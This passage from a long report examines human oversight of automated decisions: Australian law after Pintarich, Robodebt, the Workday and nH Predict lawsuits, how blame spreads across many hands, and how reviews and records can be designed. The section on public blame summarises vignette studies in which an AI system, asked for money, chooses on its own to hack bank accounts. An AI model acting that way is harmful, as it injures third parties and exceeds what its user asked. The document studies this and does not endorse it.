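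If the benefits officer approves 200 refusals with one click, a claimant could argue, on the majority's reasoning, that nobody reached a conclusion about her and that her claim is still undecided. That might help her, but the same reasoning would threaten the 7,000 claimants whose payments no person considered. Unless legislation let a computer make the decision, the office might later tell one of them that the letter granting her benefits was not a decision. It would be easier to argue that an officer who glanced at each score and agreed with it had reached a conclusion, though perhaps not one that took account of the claimant's reasons.

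The majority described their test as a general statement that might not suit all issues. The court did not have to decide whether the tax office needed to make a decision before it could cancel interest, because both sides accepted that it did. The court also refused to hear arguments based on contract and on Pintarich's reliance on the letter because he raised them too late, so someone in his position might win on other grounds.

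Kerr's approach seems better suited to automated systems. It holds an agency to what it tells people, whereas the majority let the agency benefit from its own officer's failure to read a letter. But his test doesn't ensure that anyone thought about the case, so a claimant who wants that needs a separate rule requiring human consideration.

### Australia after Pintarich

Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that lets a computer's result stand as the agency's decision. Kerr noted that Australia's business names legislation did this in 2011. More recent proposals would extend this to judgments about people. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum says these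 include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". The law would then treat a computer as able to do what the Pintarich majority looked for in a person.

The government describes the provisions more mildly. In a fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) refers to administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments, and promises safeguards. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the provisions would cover a broad range of administrative action, including many kinds of decision, though it also saw potential benefits. Its co-director Ed Santow, quoted by iTnews, warned that an automated decision would become harder to review. One amendment would make the scheme's agency publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, but it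 would not add a person to any decision. The government moved further amendments in the Senate on 18 August 2026, according to the department.

According to guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts Australian legislation, Senate committees will check whether a proposed automated system would make discretionary or evaluative decisions. They will also check whether it could restrict an official's discretion by rigidly applying fixed criteria to cases that need individual assessment.

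This problem has already arisen in aged care. From November 2025, human assessors collected information about older people, and a mandatory tool used it to classify them for funding. The assessors could not override the result. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened received a lower classification on reassessment, and that the department had 834 requests for internal review. That figure is not an error rate. The arrangement still shows why meeting the person isn't enough, since these assessors had more evidence than the benefits officer usually sees but less power to use it.

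The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a page promoting her proposal, describes the government's eventual fix as limited to "clearly incorrect" results in aged care. Her bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk decisions across government. She based it on her March 2026 policy paper and presents it as the legal framework that a royal commission recommended after Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

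The government has moved more slowly towards a general law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a consultation on a common framework. The consultation ended in January 2025, and in 2026 the government was still assigning the work of developing the framework. A narrower duty starts sooner, requiring organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose automated decision-making from 10 December 2026, according to *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*, an article by the law firm MinterEllison. The duty extends to programs that do something substantially and directly related to a significant decision, so an agency can't avoid disclosure simply by having an officer sign at the end.

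### How the tests compare

The tests ask for different things from the person involved.

| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Evidence | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Dutch draft applies it | General grasp of the algorithm and the subject | Able and free to overrule | Enough for the decision | All relevant facts, including some the model lacks | Must be able to change the result |
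| SCHUFA | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Decisive: how strongly the user relies on the score |
| AI Act | Training, and awareness of the system's limits | Able to override or stop the system | Not specified, though support is required | Able to interpret the output | Not measured |
| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Involvement must be meaningful; extent of profiling counts |
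| California | Able to interpret and use the output | Able to make or change the decision | Not specified | Output and other relevant information | No need to disagree |
| Pintarich majority | Not specified | Needed to decide | Not specified | Must consider the matter | Must reach a conclusion |
| Pintarich dissent | Not specified | Real and apparent authority | Not specified | Not specified | Need not intend the result |

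Only the Dutch draft addresses time directly, although the officer needs enough time to use anything else in the table. She could have excellent training, full authority and every document on her screen, and still be unable to read a forty-page file in three minutes. A regulator applying the other tests would have to address her workload indirectly, for example by asking how she could have analysed information she had no time to open.

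### Why organisations add a nominal reviewer

A rule that restricts decisions made without people gives organisations a reason to add someone cheaply. If an officer's signature were enough to make all 3,000 refusals count as human decisions, the benefits office could keep its model, threshold and staffing, and would no longer need an authorising law. It would pay only for one month of the officer's time. Giving each refusal a proper twenty-minute review would take 1,000 hours, or more than six officers working for a month. The office saves more by choosing the signature when the regulator examines the officer's involvement less closely.

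Definitions such as California's are meant to prevent token review from counting as human involvement. Token review is hard to prove, because the office usually holds the records of what its officer opened and how long she spent. The SCHUFA ruling requires less of this evidence, since a regulator can compare scores with outcomes instead of reconstructing anyone's thinking. The AI Act removes most of the incentive for token review by keeping its duties in place whether or not a person signs. The UK's changes reduce the incentive by allowing more decisions to be automated openly, although an organisation that wants to avoid notices and appeals still has a reason to use a token reviewer.

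The Pintarich majority's test creates the opposite temptation. The tax office was better off because its officer had not thought about the interest than it would have been if he had agreed to cancel it. An agency that wanted to remain free to change its position would have little reason to make officers read their letters, although it would usually have to prove in court that nobody had reached a conclusion.

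These incentives help explain why lawmakers keep asking for human oversight despite the mixed evidence on how reviewers perform. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that researchers wrongly treat oversight as one thing with one purpose. He distinguishes laws that require a person as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as a "supply chain input". Each form gives the person a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, and distributes accountability differently.

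Goldenfein's account also explains why an organisation might value a reviewer who does not improve its decisions. He sees oversight rules as a management tool that organisations use to balance compliance, efficiency and the allocation of liability. He goes too far when he says that studies consistently find no improvement in performance, since many experiments found that software and a person together did better than the person alone. But his explanation doesn't depend on that claim. The benefits office could find its officer useful even if she never caught a mistake, because her involvement makes the refusals look lawful and attaches a person's name to them.

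The officer best fits the role of final decision-maker, at least on paper. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, she would be more like an operator, who must understand the system and be able to stop it. The aged-care assessors, who supplied information to a tool they could not overrule, look more like an input. All of these people would satisfy a law that requires only that a human take part, though only the officer could have changed the result in an individual case.

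## Who answers when an assisted decision causes harm

A woman applies to the benefits office after several weeks in hospital. Her file has no payslip for March, and the letter explaining why is a scan that the model cannot read. The model scores her claim at 0.87, the software recommends refusal, and the officer signs after three minutes without opening the scan. The woman appeals and wins, but by then she has fallen behind with her rent and lost her flat.

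At least four parties contributed to this refusal, and each answers to different forums.

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled | Who can call them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The score, and that the file held a document she had not opened | One signature | Her manager or a disciplinary panel |
| Manager who set the threshold | That about 300 of the 3,000 monthly refusals would be wrong | The threshold of 0.8 and the officer's workload | The head of the office, internal auditors or a public inquiry |
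| Benefits office (the deployer) | How many appeals succeeded, and why | Whether to use the model, how many officers to hire and how fast to correct mistakes | A tribunal, a court, an ombudsman or parliament |
| Developer | Which documents the model could not read, and how it did in tests | The target, the fields and the instructions for use | The office, under its contract, and sometimes a regulator or a court |

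Busuioc suggests adding specialized forums, such as AI audit and standards bodies, to the traditional ones. For now, the woman can easily reach only the office, because it is the other side in her appeal. She will probably never learn the manager's name, and she has no contract with the developer, although the manager and the developer knew the most about how such refusals go wrong.

Each party also has a partly true excuse, and each relied on a check that someone else was supposed to make. The officer had no time to read the file. The manager expected the officer to catch unusual cases, the office had bought a product that passed its tests, and the developer had told the office to have a person check every refusal.

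### Many hands and one signature

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Bovens describes four strategies for dealing with it. Thompson too favoured judging each official by her own contribution, after asking whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applies the problem of many hands to software and lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The developer's contract with the benefits office may well contain such a disclaimer.

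When many people contribute to a decision, each of them is not necessarily less responsible. The woman would have received her money if the officer had opened the letter, if the manager had sent every claim with a missing document for a longer review, or if the developer had made the software flag unread scans. Each could have changed the result alone, so each scores the full 1 on the counterfactual measure that Douer and Meyer describe. It is harder to find out who could have done what, and outsiders rarely have the records.

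In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) argues that better records may not help. He distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability. In his example of a rejected job applicant, the data scientist, the software provider, the recruiter and the compliance officer can each explain their own part of the decision, but none can account for all of it.

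Heilbrunn's distinction is useful, but he claims that the more organisations improve their audits, the harder it becomes to find anyone who can take responsibility. His paper is an unrefereed draft that offers no data for this claim. He also assumes that people can answer only for what they understand. The head of the benefits office may not understand the model, but a tribunal or a parliamentary committee can still ask her why she used a model she didn't understand.

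When forums do look for an individual, they may choose the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and said less about how automation had left them poorly prepared.

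The benefits officer is in a similar position. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, in *Computer Says No* (2021), point out that staff who use such tools usually keep the final responsibility for decisions but have no say in whether or how their employer introduces the tools. Their managers also often expect them to work faster. Still, Elish's warning about where blame tends to fall does not prove that any particular operator is innocent.

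### Suing over a refusal

The woman's simplest legal route is the appeal she has already won. A benefits tribunal decides whether she was entitled to the money, whichever of the officer, the threshold or the model caused the mistake. The refusal was the office's decision, so the office has to correct it. But she has also lost her home, and an appeal usually restores only the payments.

She might sue for negligence to recover that loss. In common-law countries, such as England and Australia, she would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

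Causation is easiest to prove against the officer. If the officer had opened the letter, she would have paid the claim. To win against the developer, the woman would have to show that a more careful developer would have built a model that scored her differently, and she has no access to the model. Negligence law could therefore create its own crumple zone. But an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the office would pay even if the court found only the officer at fault.

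The other two elements are serious obstacles. Courts often hesitate to impose a duty of care on agencies that administer a statutory scheme. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the child maintenance agency owed no such duty to a family who said it had mishandled their case. The woman's loss is also pure economic loss, meaning money lost without personal injury or property damage, which negligence law compensates only in limited situations.

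One of those situations arises when someone reasonably relies on a careless statement. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 because a chatbot on its website had misdescribed its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so a company that uses software to deal with the public still has to answer for the information it gives them.

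### When the vendor counts as the employer

Discrimination law offers another route if wrongful refusals fall more heavily on a protected group. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately. A claimant alleging disparate impact must identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. She does not have to prove intent, which matters when nobody designed the model to discriminate.

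The leading case about a software vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Workday replied that it only supplies software and is not an employer.

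In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the disparate impact claims to continue.

1. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. A third party is an agent in this sense if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform.
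3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated these functions to its software.

Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also saw no reason to treat a function differently because software performs it. Otherwise, an outside firm whose staff rejected applicants by hand would have to obey discrimination law, but could escape it by selling software that did the same thing.

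At the hearing, the court asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. The employers would not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, which Lin thought Congress had already closed by including agents in the statutes.

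The order did not decide whether Workday discriminated against anyone, because a judge at that stage has to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She also rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, since Mobley found the jobs himself. Workday denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told ITPro that Workday's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

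Her later rulings have mostly let the case continue. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on those claims. But the plaintiffs lost an important dispute about evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused them Workday's bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The people a product affects may therefore be unable to find out how it treats different groups, even if its developer knows.

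The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of possibly millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have already joined the age discrimination claim. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

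Workday is using the problem of many hands as a defence. If control really is spread across thousands of employers, Workday may be right that no single answer fits every applicant. But each applicant would then have to sue separately over one rejection. Experts say there have been few such lawsuits, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI software, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The plaintiffs answer that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so a court can decide once whether that design produces a disparity.

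The agency theory applies to employment and would not help the woman refused benefits, but its logic resembles that of the SCHUFA judgment. Both courts looked at what the supplier's software did, and neither accepted that the customer's formal power to decide determined the supplier's legal position.

### What EU product liability leaves out

In the EU, someone harmed by software will soon be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective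 if the manufacturer refuses.

The directive would probably not help the woman with the hospital letter. It covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of personal data. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, state that pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Unpaid benefits and a lost tenancy are economic losses. She might have a claim if the refusal had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, which the directive counts as personal injury, but she would still have to establish that the scoring software was defective. The directive better fits a hospital patient who was sent home too early because of faulty software.

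The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose money because of a model therefore depend mainly on national law.

### Robodebt: no reviewer to blame

Robodebt shows who answers when an institution removes the reviewer. From 2015, the Australian government compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips before raising such debts, but under Robodebt the recipient had to find the evidence.

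Averaging annual income gives the wrong fortnightly figures for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she receives benefits. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The system would show $500 of unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights. It used no predictive model, and its arithmetic was correct.

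In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to set aside debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and the decisions went unpublished, so they helped only the people who had complained, and the scheme continued. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The government did not admit liability in the settlement, so it did not establish that the government had been negligent. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

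The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could question ministers and officials under oath. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The department responsible for social security policy had received legal advice in 2014 that this kind of averaging was unlawful, but the proposal still went to Cabinet. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the finding.

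In 2024, a separate investigation by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The commission could not sanction those who had already left.

Because no officer signed each debt, there was no officer to take the blame, and investigators had to look at the people who had designed, approved and defended the scheme. They identified many of them, which is evidence that automation does not make responsibility disappear. But identifying them took a royal commission with powers that no ordinary claimant has, and its report came eight years after the scheme began.

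### nH Predict: did the doctors decide?

In the litigation over nH Predict, by contrast, UnitedHealth says that people made the coverage decisions. The company, the largest American health insurer, runs Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* over refusals to keep paying for such care.

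Their complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the model's estimates to override the patients' own doctors, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from those estimates. It also alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

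The reversals don't establish the 90% error rate that the complaint attributes to the model. If an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, because nobody re-examined the other 99,800. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to examine refusals that nobody challenged.

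In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced the state laws behind them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could examine whether UnitedHealth had kept to its contract. Like Lin in the Workday case, Tunheim was assessing the complaint rather than the evidence, and he did not find that the model had replaced anyone's judgment.

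The surviving claims suggest that an institution that promises a human decision can also be liable for breaking that promise, even if no statute requires a person to decide. To win, the families will probably need evidence of what the reviewers did, such as how often they departed from the estimate and what happened to those who did. Everyone could see that Robodebt had removed the human check, but UnitedHealth's doctors, if the allegations are true, were still there and had little influence.

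### Whom people blame

Courts and inquiries work under public pressure, so how people assign blame when software is involved matters. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read short stories in which a person and an AI system cause bank accounts to be hacked, then rate how much blame each deserved from 0 to 100.

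| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking, and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the hacking, and the person does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed whichever party chose the crime, but they judged people more harshly than machines for the same act. A person who hacked accounts on instructions received a score of 87, while an AI that did the same received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

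Other results depended on how the story described the AI. When a new group read that the AI consisted of a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, average blame for the user who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding the company that developed the AI to the story also reduced blame for the user but hardly changed judgments of the AI.

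*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In one, 406 participants read about a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Half read that she waited eight hours and then received medication, and the other half read that she died. Those who read that she died blamed the hospital, the developer and the AI more. The difference was largest for the hospital, even though it had made the same choices in both versions.

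In another study, 209 participants considered a case in which an AI system rejected a job applicant. They blamed the developer and the company using the system more when it said it had rejected her because she was a woman than when it gave a neutral explanation or none, but they did not blame the AI more. A neutral explanation did not change how much they blamed the developer, the company or the AI. This gives reason to doubt that explainable systems will by themselves lead people to the responsible human.

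These experiments do not directly test Elish's moral crumple zone, because none of the stories had an employee approving a machine's recommendation, and the "user" in the second set of studies was an organisation. Participants often blamed the AI or its developer heavily, so the results do not suggest that people always blame the nearest human. The participants were also reading about fictional cases online, and they may judge differently on a jury.

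Even so, public blame looks like a poor way to divide responsibility fairly. It rises when a decision turns out badly by chance, and falls when an account of the events mentions another participant. Some of it goes to a machine that cannot pay compensation or change a policy. Lima and colleagues warn that AI systems could then shield the people who ought to answer for the harm. A company that could choose how to describe its software would have some influence over who was blamed.

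Lima and colleagues also asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct, and participants' answers were steadier. In the hiring study, on a scale from 0 to 6, the developer averaged 4.1, the company 4.0 and the AI 2.7, and the explanation made no significant difference. In the hospital study, these ratings did not depend on whether the patient died. A forum would do better to start from such duties, which it can establish without knowing how bad the outcome was, and then ask who failed to meet them.

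### The officer or the office

American discrimination law already has an answer to whether individuals or institutions should be liable. In the Workday order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to address *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not liable under two of the federal statutes. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers and so was unlikely to have wanted to expose individual employees to liability, and that an employer that has to pay for its employees' discrimination will quickly stop it. Judge Lin found that neither reason protected Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources and is not alleged to be under its customers' tight control.

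The second reason is a strong argument for holding institutions accountable in general. The benefits office can pay the woman, change the threshold and hire more officers, none of which the officer can do. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", which comes from one person's decisions, from "wholesale bias", which comes from applying the same automated method to everyone. Disciplining one officer might correct retail bias, but wholesale bias would continue under her replacement.

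The argument assumes mistakes are expensive for the institution, but the office loses nothing on wrong refusals that nobody challenges. A public body also pays compensation out of taxes, so the people who made the decision may lose nothing. Robodebt illustrates Thompson's case for personal responsibility, because the Commonwealth's payment alone would not have exposed the officials who knew about the legal advice.

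Individual accountability also has drawbacks, which depend on who is held accountable. An officer who fears blame for overriding the model can protect herself by signing whatever it recommends, as the evidence from bail courts suggests. A manager who expects to explain the threshold has a reason to find out how many wrong refusals it produces. Personal accountability is therefore likely to do more good when applied to the people who design and run the system than to those who process its cases.

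It seems fairest for the office to answer to the woman for the whole decision, without making her prove who was at fault. Each person should then answer for what she knew and controlled, within the office and, if the harm is widespread, to an inquiry. The manager would have to defend the threshold and the wrong refusals she knew it would produce. The office could pursue the developer under the contract if the instructions had not made clear that the model ignored scanned pages. The officer would have to explain why she did not open the letter, and having only three minutes per file would be a good reason, though it would not be if she had been given twenty.

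## How to build a node whose decisions can be questioned and reversed

The officer who refused the woman with the hospital letter had the authority to pay her claim but did not have time to open the letter. To make the officer a real judgment node, the office has to give her better working conditions, keep records that others can check, and let someone stop the model when it goes wrong.

### Four conditions for effective review

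In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is meant to reduce risk. The officer can prevent a wrong refusal only if there is an action that would stop it, she knows when to take that action, and she is able and willing to take it.

| Condition | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can pay the claim or ask for another document, and her decision stands |
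| Understanding | She knows that the model cannot read scans, and she can open the hospital letter |
| Self-control | She is still alert enough late in the afternoon to read a file properly |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch wrong refusals |

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. If the officer has no time to open the letter, she lacks the understanding she needs, so she is a poor safeguard and it is unfair to blame her. All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough.

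An arrangement that helps with one condition can harm another. An officer who has to explain her decisions may read more carefully, but if only overrides need a report, the requirement can deter her from overriding the model. Conflicting duties can also distort her intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. In the benefits office, an officer whose bonus depended on closing files would face a similar conflict.

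Managers often take these conditions for granted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes some mistaken assumptions, including that reviewers have real authority, know what to do and have suitable tools for overriding a system. Poland's public employment service made several of these mistakes. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

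Hiring well-meaning officers may not be enough to ensure that they act on good intentions. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in which an AI system advised on hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits officer may care about wrong refusals only as much as her managers do.

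The office also can't assume that the system will hand over unusual cases by itself. The hospital patient's score of 0.87 looks like any other 0.87, because the model has no field for the letter. The office therefore needs a separate rule that marks every claim containing a document the model did not process. Adding an explanation of the score would not solve this. In a study of 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation.

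### What an officer can examine in two minutes or twenty

The amount of time per file determines what the officer can find out, and the office can calculate what it costs.

| | Two minutes per refusal | Twenty minutes per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month for 3,000 refusals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Full-time officers, at 160 hours each | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| What she can check | Whether the wage record has the right name, whether savings exceed the limit, whether any document is unread | What the letter says, whether its dates explain the missing payslip, what the claimant says by telephone |
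| What she can write down | A standard code | A reason that the claimant can dispute |

Suppose the longer review catches 240 of the 300 wrong refusals and the shorter one catches 30. The longer review takes just over four hours for each mistake caught, and the shorter one takes a little over three. A manager who looked only at hours per mistake would prefer the shorter review, even though it leaves 270 people without money they are entitled to.

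The office could also spend more time on some files than on others. If 600 of the 3,000 files contain an unread document, spending twenty minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the rest would take 280 hours. This works well only if most of the wrong refusals are among the 600, so the office would first have to check that by properly reviewing a random sample of all 3,000.

### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

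An officer's careful work is of little use to a tribunal without a record of what she did. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework for keeping such records, based on English administrative law. Under that law, courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the best one. For example, the official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A court could apply this rule to the hospital claim without understanding the model's weights, because it would only have to establish that the letter was in the file and that neither the model nor the officer used it.

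The framework divides the process into four stages and twelve steps, from defining the problem to disclosing records to outsiders. The table shows how the stages apply to the benefits office.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Who chose the threshold of 0.8 and why, what risks they considered, and what the developer must disclose under its contract |
| Model building | Why investigators' rulings became the target, which fields the model uses, and how it performed in tests |
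| Decision-making | The model version and score, what the officer saw and opened, what she decided and why, and what happened to the claimant |
| Investigation | Audits, what they found, what the office changed, and which records it gave to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. The benefits office's manual may require officers to read every document, while the log shows that nobody opened the letter. The office should also keep the version of the model that scored each claim, because if the developer later refits the model, rerunning the claim could give a different score from the one the officer saw.

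The officer's reasons matter just as much when she agrees with the model. A tribunal can learn nothing from "Agreed with recommendation", so she should write something like "Savings of £19,000 exceed the limit; bank statement checked". This gives the claimant something to dispute and shows that she looked at something besides the score. If she has to give a reason in both cases, overriding the model also takes no extra paperwork, which might otherwise deter her. If each reason takes a minute to write, the twenty-minute review has to include that minute, which adds up to 50 hours for 3,000 reasons.

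Recording everything would be a mistake, though. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too many records can make a process harder to understand and can expose private information about the people it affects. A tribunal needs to know that the officer read the hospital letter, but it doesn't need a recording of every mouse movement. They also point out that good records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. Their framework is a proposal, and they have not tested it in a working office.

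### Measures that might improve review

The benefits office could adopt several measures to make review more effective, but there is little evidence for most of them. Green cites experiments for only one, in which people record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's output. The EDPS recommends planted test cases, second reviews and appeals, but reports no trials of their effects.

Having officers record a view before they see the score improves some decisions and also produces useful data. Suppose officers initially want to pay 400 of the 3,000 claims, but change 250 of those decisions to refusals after seeing the score. The office can then investigate a sample of the 250. If most of those claimants were eligible, showing the score is doing harm. Sterz and colleagues note, however, that people are less willing to accept a system that makes them think about a case first. Another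 problem is that if almost every file that reaches an officer in the benefits office has a recommendation to refuse, she can guess the recommendation without seeing it.

**Planted test cases.** Airports use software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. The benefits office could plant old claims with known answers and attach wrong recommendations to them, which would give officers the prompt feedback they rarely get from appeals. According to the EDPS, research has found that showing people a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias, which gives some reason to expect planted cases to help.

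The results would also show roughly what share of mistakes officers catch. If they caught 45 of 60 planted cases, their true rate would probably be between 63% and 84%. Eight officers sharing the 60 cases would each see only seven or eight, too few to rank them fairly. Officers might also do better on planted cases than on real ones if they learned to recognise the planted ones.

**Independent second review.** A second officer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide separately. The EDPS says separate decisions reduce the influence of the first person's judgment. But a second review of every claim could do more harm than good. Suppose each officer catches 80% of the 300 wrong refusals but mistakenly pays 10% of the 2,700 ineligible claims, and their mistakes are independent. If either officer can approve payment, the pair catches 96% of the wrong refusals, 48 more than one officer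 would, but also pays 243 more ineligible claims. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong payment, correcting those 48 refusals only makes up for 192 wrong payments, so the second review makes the overall result worse and takes another 1,000 hours. The office would do better to review a random sample twice and use the disagreements to find out where officers go wrong.

An appeal brings in the person who knows most about the claim, and it can correct mistakes that the officer and the model share. But appeals come late and many people never file one, so the office still needs the random investigations that also check the model's calibration. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample. Sampling can still reveal a faulty rule, which the office can then correct for everyone.

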